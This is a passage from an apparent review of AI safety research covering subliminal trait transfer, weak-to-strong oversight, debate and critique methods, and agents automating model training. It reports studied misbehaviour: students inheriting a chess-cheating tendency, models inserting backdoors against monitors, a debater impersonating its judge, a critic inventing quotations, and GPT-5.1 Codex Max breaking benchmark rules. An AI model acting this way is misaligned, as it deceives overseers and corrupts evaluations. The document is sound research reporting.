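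which can't be negative. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step that reduced some loss, a small enough step by the student can't increase that loss.

The argument fails if the student's parameters work differently from the teacher's. In a second toy model, the liking for owls is still a, but the number answer is b − a. Learning to answer 0.1 moves a to −0.05, so this student likes owls less than before.

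The theorem covers one small step, while real students take hundreds or thousands. It gives no minimum size for the effect, because JΔ can be close to zero. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a change in its parameters. In the usual experiment, the trait comes from a prompt and the teacher has the same parameters as the student, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. The theorem makes subliminal learning less surprising, but most of the experiments need a further explanation.

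### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief and colleagues blame the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, a rank-8 correction adjusts 16,000, and a rank-1 correction adjusts 2,000.

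With Qwen2.5-7B, the student's preference for cats was strongest at LoRA rank 8 and disappeared at rank 256. Preferences for other animals peaked at higher ranks, and the student inherited none of them under full fine-tuning, including the preference for cats. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that transfer peaks at a middle rank. The best step size depends on the rank, and when they tuned it separately for each rank, the peak vanished and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

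Feng and colleagues then showed that other constraints have the same effect as a low rank. A rank-256 student trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference, but with a penalty on large weights it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student. More distinct lists also helped, though full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than rank 2 did. They suspect that constraints favour simple solutions. A student with a million adjustable numbers can fit each quirk in the lists separately, while a tightly constrained one may fit many quirks at once through a general preference for cats.

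Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters, so transfer does not require LoRA. However, Nief and colleagues were right that the effect is weak or absent when larger models are fully fine-tuned on ordinary amounts of data. Feng and colleagues reported each result at the step size that gave the strongest transfer, so typical training may transfer less.

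*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty for moving away from the base model's output probabilities, strong at first and then relaxed, greatly reduced transfer while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task. This penalty may have helped where a penalty on the weights didn't because it acts directly on behaviour early in training, while a penalty on the weights only makes the change simpler. No one has yet tested the two side by side. The effect of data also varies, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports settings in which more examples didn't increase transfer.

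Nief and colleagues also found that a student's inherited trait can depend on its system prompt, and this second finding has held up better. They had trained their students with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". When they tested the cat student with no system prompt, the rate fell from 39.0% to 2.6%. When they applied the student's learned correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect returned. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

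### The steering-vector account

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for what passes from teacher to student. When a model reads text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues made one by subtracting the average activations under a neutral prompt from the average under a prompt to love cats.

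When researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations but left the prompt in place, students trained on the teacher's numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, students did acquire the preference. Training also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

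This would explain why only some traits pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen and found that the more strongly an animal's vector steered the model, the better the preference for that animal tended to pass to a student, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor training produced a preference. It would also explain why the base model matters, because different models represent cats with different directions.

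The researchers acknowledge some of the gaps in their account. In Qwen, the vector doesn't reproduce the whole effect, and nearly all of their teacher models acquired their traits from prompts. Nief and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, so the researchers' claim that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each parameter separately, doesn't hold in general.

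*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes members of the original one, tested a trait that is hard to describe as a direction. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a skill that no pretraining text could have taught. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed all digits and any words that appeared in the task's prompt. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. As in the three-word example, the words alone conveyed less than the probabilities. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer in the right format.

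Dubiński and colleagues also searched for a steering vector that would give an untrained model the same skill. The best one matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs outside the training range it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. This is evidence against a single vector being the whole explanation, but they added the vector at only one layer, so a combination of vectors might do better.

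In other tests, the team passed a hidden rule and a tendency to cheat from teacher to student. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the prompt contained a man's name. In a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with the board, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for control students. The researchers had used a steering vector to make this teacher cheat, so the result fits Blank and colleagues' account. The most plausible reading at present is that simple preferences pass mainly as a direction in the activations, and that skills involve something more.

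### Nearby traits and pictures

The trait a student picks up is not always the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested sets of 30 colours, animals or cities in five open models. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of cases, at least one of the 29 other traits gained more than the teacher's own, compared with about 97% if the gains were random. The student therefore receives a specific signal, along with a more general one that favours related traits. A test for only the teacher's exact trait could miss the general signal.

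Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images, only on lists of numbers. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved closer to those of pictures showing the teacher's trait. When an image generator used a student whose teacher's trait was cats to process its prompts, the share of pictures showing cats for "My favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colours and art styles barely changed.

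The students often learned the topic without the attitude. They named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers when the teacher loved cats and 39% when it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. Students did pick up the attitude for some traits, such as the colour crimson. Amjith and colleagues compare their results to a steering vector, since adding one constant vector to the base model shifted its pictures even more than training had. But they used only one base model and always a rank-8 correction, so they can't rule out that the training method produced the vector.

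### Teachers with a different base model

Both the theorem and the steering account suggest that transfer should fail between different models. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They fine-tuned many students under different settings and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

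| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate families | 14% | 2.5 |

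All of these counts were far above chance, so a shared base model isn't necessary, but it makes a very large difference. These models have between 160 million and about a billion parameters, and nobody has run an equally controlled test on large ones.

Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies had found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so how the numbers carry the signal seems to differ between models.

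### What filtering can't guarantee

Suppose a company's model has an undetected tendency to cheat, and the company uses it to write mathematics solutions for training its next model. A filter could confirm that every solution is correct and that none mentions cheating. In the number experiments, the data passed equally strict checks, and the student still picked up the teacher's trait. Filtering text by its meaning therefore can't guarantee that data from a model with an undetected fault is safe to train on. The risk is greatest when teacher and student share a base model, which is common when a company trains a family of models.

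More natural text can carry traits as well. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. A judge model given the target preference removes every answer in which it detects even a subtle hint of it. Students still acquire the preference, sometimes even when they come from a different model family than the teacher. Later readers could often spot traces in the remaining answers, so a better filter might have helped. Researchers can also pass on a bias without generating any text, by selecting from an existing set of preference pairs the ones that a biased model would favour most and training a student on them.

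In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher contributes only probabilities, so filtering the text can remove even less of the teacher's influence. Tang and colleagues found that the student still picks up the teacher's preferences, and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Removing animal names from the comparison between the two models' probabilities sharply reduced the effect, but some of it remained.

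These experiments don't show how often harmful traits pass from teacher to student in commercial training. Most of them trained students almost entirely on data from a strongly biased teacher, and the trait was rarely as strong in the students as in the teacher.

### Detecting an inherited trait

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that looks for the trait in the data before anyone trains on it. If the teacher was a base model given a prompt, then in theory that prompt makes the base model more likely to produce the data than any other prompt would. SALVE therefore searches for the prompt that makes the data most likely. It first uses gradient descent to find a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that makes the data likely but can't be read as text. It then asks the model to put the soft prompt into words, and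 builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the data most likely.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on four sets of number lists, each for a different animal. Of the 20 prompts it recovered, 18 named the right animal, compared with 7 of 20 for an earlier method and none for seven other methods. From the cat lists, SALVE recovered a prompt describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". It also worked on some data that had failed to change a student, and students did pick up the trait from that data once the training was changed. A student's failure to pick up a trait is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

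Hu and colleagues also mixed the lists with unrelated data, and SALVE identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed a student's behaviour. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. It also works only if a short prompt can express the trait, and Dubiński and colleagues found no prompt that matched their students' performance at counting letters or predicting the random network. SALVE could therefore miss a skill, and perhaps a complicated fault.

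Amjith and colleagues instead examine the trained student, using a "weight lens" that compares its weights with the base model's to find which words the difference makes more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including colours that never appeared in the generated pictures. The method works without the training data but needs the weights of both models, which outsiders don't have for closed systems. The tests also covered only traits with simple names, such as cats or purple. Neither method has yet been tested on a fault that nobody planted.

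## Can a weaker overseer correct a stronger learner?

A grader can also fail because the work is too difficult for it to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person can still approve or reject the code, but she can't reliably tell whether it is safe to run.

As the model improves, it stops making the mistakes its overseer can see, so the faulty programs that remain look sound to her. The filtering formula shows that once she accepts faulty programs at the same rate as sound ones, her approval carries no information about quality.

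Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. One is scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The overseer usually gets help from other models. The other is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the overseer works unaided and the trainer relies on the learner to generalise beyond the overseer's mistakes.

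### Learning past the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested weak-to-strong generalisation with a small model in the role of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on these labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

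PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

A supervisor score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 90% give a PGR of 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

A student can do better than its labels because random mistakes in them, like a grader's, cancel out over many examples. It can still learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as when a supervisor mislabels every statement that contains a negation. Burns and colleagues add that a strong pretrained model often already knows how to do the task, so the labels only have to show it which task to do.

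"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The stronger student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
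| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further training on the conversations without their ratings, which added roughly 10–20% |

The preference result is the most worrying, because reward models in RLHF are trained to predict preferences. The confidence term rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. Like sharpening, it helps when the model's confident answers tend to be right, but it made some results worse. Training through intermediate models, where each model labels data for a slightly larger one, helped much less on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

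Burns and colleagues give two reasons the analogy with human overseers may be too optimistic. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no special practice at imitating small models. Pretraining text also probably contained questions similar to the test questions, but may contain nothing similar to superhuman work. They tested the second concern with an image model trained without labels. When an older image classifier supervised it, the PGR was still 40% to 60%, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen the task before.

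One follow-up, *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024), strengthened the supervisor by combining several weak models token by token, and found that the student improved significantly. But if the weak models share a mistake, combining them leaves it in the labels.

### Iterated amplification

Some work is hard for a person to judge as a whole but easier in parts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see which design works better could take ten years. In iterated amplification, a person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the improved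 model helps the person with harder questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. The loop repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). AlphaZero improves similarly, by training its network to match its own search. But in AlphaZero the rules of the game determine who won, while here the only standard is how the person splits the questions and weighs the answers.

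The method assumes that a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues note that the advantage can be small and the collaboration inefficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

They tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, using a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model gets a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find where an item is after eight shuffles, the program asks the model where it is after four, then where an item starting from that position would be after four more. A model that has learned four shuffles can thus help produce training data for eight. On all five puzzles, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations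 of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training.

Errors can build up in this scheme. If each of two subanswers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the combined answer is right about 90% of the time. With three more levels of splitting, this falls to 44%, unless training corrects some of the errors. The puzzles were easy to split by a known rule, and Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

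### Debate

In debate, a second model looks for faults that the overseer would miss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) has two copies of a model answer a question and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each copy for winning. The trained model can answer questions without a debate. The method depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

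Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499, and the judge has no time to count. The other debater, Bob, asks Alice how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. If her two counts add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob says which. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

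Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle the problems in a class called NP by checking one finished answer. If the judge instead watches a long debate between perfect players, they can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is far larger. The paper presents this only as an analogy, since neither people nor language models are perfect players.

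Their experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. The players couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, but debaters who argue in words can make false claims.

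Irving and colleagues also worry that people may believe whatever they already wanted to hear, even after someone refutes it.

### Critiques and solutions that are easier to check

In critique, the shortest form of debate, one model points out the faults in an answer. The method depends on people being able to check a specific complaint more easily than they can find the fault themselves. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT to review code for the people who grade ChatGPT's answers (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score highly on it.

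The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to these reviews 63% of the time for mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, and over 80% of the time for inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

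Inserting bugs is a clever way to get known answers, because a person can break a program that she couldn't fully review. But the contractors who rated the critiques could see a description of the bug, and people won't have one for a mistake they don't understand.

A trainer can also reward the learner for solutions that are easier to check, instead of improving the reviewer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones on grade-school mathematics problems. A larger prover earned the most reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played a helpful role, and with wrong solutions when it played a sneaky one. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

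The method assumes that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. This held in Kirchner and colleagues' tests. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The verifier also became harder to fool. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for legibility a legibility tax. Their training needs known answers, so it can't start from scratch on problems that nobody can solve.

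### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

All of these methods could work for a slightly stronger learner and fail for a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a usually stronger opponent, the Houdini. They rate both with Elo scores, as in chess, so that the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

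where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, and general ability may help the overseer and the model it oversees by different amounts. In debate, stronger models were better judges but were no better at defeating the judge as debaters. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, general ability helped the Houdini, which writes the backdoor, more than the Guard, which tries to detect it. This was mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

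Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of overseers would help, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If ability counts equally in both roles, the final model is 400 points above the first overseer, and the game gives the Guard no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps of 200 points both succeed 6% of the time. If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, the success rate is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. A chain therefore helps only if the game favours the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the success rate.

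With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a company. The rates are lower for larger gaps. These estimates come from fitted curves and simplified games, and nobody ran the full chains of oversight, so the exact percentages matter less than the large differences between games.

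The value of debate may also depend less on the overall gap than on what the critic can add. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Compared with hearing only the proposer's defence, adding a critic raised the judge's score for classifying answers as right or wrong by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

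Debate may help human judges more than weak AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific topic, before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser, who argued for the right claim in some cases and the wrong one in others, didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

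The human result is encouraging but modest, because guessing would give 50%. The design ensured that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, which left a lot of room for correction. The data don't support Carro and colleagues' report that the benefit carried over to related claims, because accuracy on those rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

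### Training with debate

These studies gave judges finished debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead used debate to train a model, which also tests whether the judge remains reliable when the learner is trying to exploit it. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the debate by voting eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

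Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's stayed near its peak. This stability is useful because a trainer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

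The peak was only slightly higher with Bob, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, but they measure from the result without Bob, whereas Burns and colleagues measure from the supervisor's own score. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. From that baseline, the PGR is about 76% with Bob and 56% without him.

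Bob also tried to exploit the judge. In early runs, he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. They think that without such limits, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy rose almost to its level with the stronger judge. Extra rounds may therefore help when training with a weak judge, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

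Another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training improved the solutions, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They point out that Wells and colleagues used a less capable model, limited the length of its reasoning, and gave it easier problems, most of which it could solve before training. These differences make it unclear why debate reduced reward hacking in one experiment but not in the other.

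### Is judging easier than producing?

Scalable oversight relies heavily on the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. Finding a proof may take years, but a patient reader can check each step, and a program such as Lean can check an entire formal proof. A weaker checker can supervise a much stronger prover because the difficulty of checking a step doesn't depend on how hard the step was to find.

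The idea is much less certain for a research plan. To judge a proposal for a new kind of battery, a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as someone writing a good one, including which materials have already failed, whether the measurements are possible and what else the money could pay for. The outcome may take years to appear, and a poor result could be bad luck. The author needs only one plan that looks good, so the reviewer has to notice every serious flaw. Training makes this worse, because a learner rewarded for approval will learn which flaws reviewers tend to miss.

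Even in mathematics, judging an answer can require solving the problem. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right. A gap in Alice's reasoning didn't show that the answer was wrong, so a judge that found one might still have to solve the problem itself.

Defenders of scalable oversight reply that the reviewer doesn't have to judge the whole plan alone. With iterated amplification, she could ask separately about the materials, the measurements and the cost. With debate, she only has to decide whether the critic's strongest objection is sound. Irving and colleagues apply the same argument to a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step. They also want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled, so that the model doesn't have to claim false certainty.

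The reply is strongest when a single flaw is enough to reject the plan. Many plans depend instead on a balance of weak reasons. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each reason, so that a critic can challenge only the reasons stated with too much confidence, but they say this needs testing because people find such arguments hard to judge. A dishonest debater might also build an argument so tangled that the judge can't evaluate it. Elasky and colleagues cite theoretical work on a form of debate designed to reduce this risk.

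The best evidence for debate in training still comes from mathematics problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective tasks, and they plan to study these next.

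## How much of the training of new models do AI agents already run?

In iterated amplification and debate, people still choose the data, the method and the settings. Developers can also hand these choices to an AI agent, which finds or writes data, runs a training script on another model, and uses the resulting score to decide what to try next. Each attempt is a whole training run, and the score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule.

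In most of these systems, the agent trains another model without changing its own parameters, and it keeps its earlier results in notes and log files. Success therefore shows that one model can train another, but not that a model can improve itself.

### PostTrainBench

Most later studies use *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test from March 2026. It gave an agent a base model, one benchmark on which to improve that model, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, but no data or starter code. The agent could use any method, but it couldn't train on the test questions, alter the scoring or hand in a different model. If a judge model found a violation, the run got only the base model's score. The test covered all 28 combinations of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks.

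In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions for HumanEval. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent searched the web for a training set, wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems from it, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, when it was only 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then found that the trained model wouldn't load because a file was missing. With the file in place, the model solved 28.7% of the problems. The agent used its remaining 48 minutes to train once more, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%. The calls to Claude cost $4.62.

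The overall score is a weighted average, in which each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score).

The official score is that of the versions that the models' own developers trained to follow instructions. These versions scored 27.5 points higher than the base models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 83.5 points higher on BFCL, which tests whether a model can write a correctly formatted function call. Tests with smaller gains get more weight, so one point on AIME counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL.

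Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the official models 51.1%. Progress had been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 9.9%.

Much of the gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The base models averaged 8.5% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing gives 25%, because they often didn't answer in a form the scorer could read. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few examples without training them, the overall score rose to 18.1%. That increase is about two-thirds of the improvement Opus 4.6 achieved by training. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, but consider getting from there to 50% much harder.

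Agents beat the official models in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's version scores 67%. An agent also raised SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, compared with 84% for the official version, and Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, where the official version scores 31%. The GPQA lead is too small to mean much. The BFCL results are more impressive because official training can take thousands of GPU hours, but Google was training a general assistant, while the agent was training for a single test. The judge also caught GPT-5.1 Codex Max breaking the rules on BFCL with three of the four base models, although those runs earned it no credit.

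The agents could use any training method, and nearly all chose to fine-tune on examples. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents focused on data and settings instead, and many stopped well before the ten-hour limit. They applied a standard recipe competently, but the benchmark provides little evidence that they could invent a new one.

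### Newer scores

Several groups have since reported much higher scores, but under different conditions. The benchmark's team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder, and had written rules for version 1.2 by September. Hardware and added software also differ. GPT-5.4's scores range from 19.0 to 26.9 across four papers, so a difference of two or three points between papers is weak evidence that one agent is better.

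The highest of those scores comes from *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), published in June, before version 1.1. *AutoTrainess* gives the agent running the training a set of procedures based on how experienced engineers work. Before training, for example, the agent has to check its data against the format of the real test, and after each round it has to record what failed and why. This human know-how raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.21 to 26.94 and that of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 12.13 to 19.58.

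In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues put the know-how for training models into the agent's parameters instead. They built an automatic pipeline that searched recent conference papers and a public testing platform for datasets, and turned 281 of them into practice tasks. In each task, a stronger model tried to train a small model to do better on one dataset. The researchers kept the record of a session only if the agent had worked sensibly, hadn't cheated and had achieved a measurable improvement. They then distilled the skill of training models into two Qwen models by fine-tuning them on the remaining 324 sessions.

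The larger student, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 13.08 to 29.95 on version 1.1. Before its own training, it completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and it improved the model it was training in 26. On a shorter version of the benchmark, which OpenAI had introduced to test GPT-5.6, the student scored 53.29 with both filters, 30.66 when the researchers checked only how the agent had worked, and 26.13 when they checked only whether the score had improved. An agent can raise a score through a badly run experiment, and a student that copies that experiment also learns its bad habits.

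Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.36. These scores are less comparable with official ones because Gao and colleagues used a weaker GPU but also gave every agent the AutoTrainess procedures and downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had found in published runs. They point out that their agent trains smaller models and hasn't yet trained a successor to itself.

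The highest score so far comes from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which addresses the agents' habit of sticking with their first plan. It chooses candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the training at a time, such as the data or the training method, to make clear what caused any change in the score. The agent changed its training objective or data source between consecutive runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the same model in ordinary Claude Code. With GLM-5.2, it scored 39.02. The same model scored 31.70 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.23 in OpenAI's Codex.

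The paper doesn't specify the benchmark version. Its scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3 match the official version 1.1 scores that Gao and colleagues list, so most of the comparison probably uses that version. But the paper's score for Claude Opus 4.8 is about a point lower than theirs, and it copies the AutoTrainess score from the June paper. The 7-point gain over Claude Code running the same model is better evidence for the method than the 3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

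| Agent | Score | Version and conditions | Same model without the added system or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Original | – |
| GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess | 26.94 | Original, on an H20 GPU | 23.21 |
| RSI-Dojo, 35 billion parameters | 29.95 | 1.1, on a weaker GPU | 13.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.84 | 1.1, official | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.23 | Probably 1.1 | – |
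| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.02 | Probably 1.1 | 31.70 |
| Official models | 51.1 | – | – |

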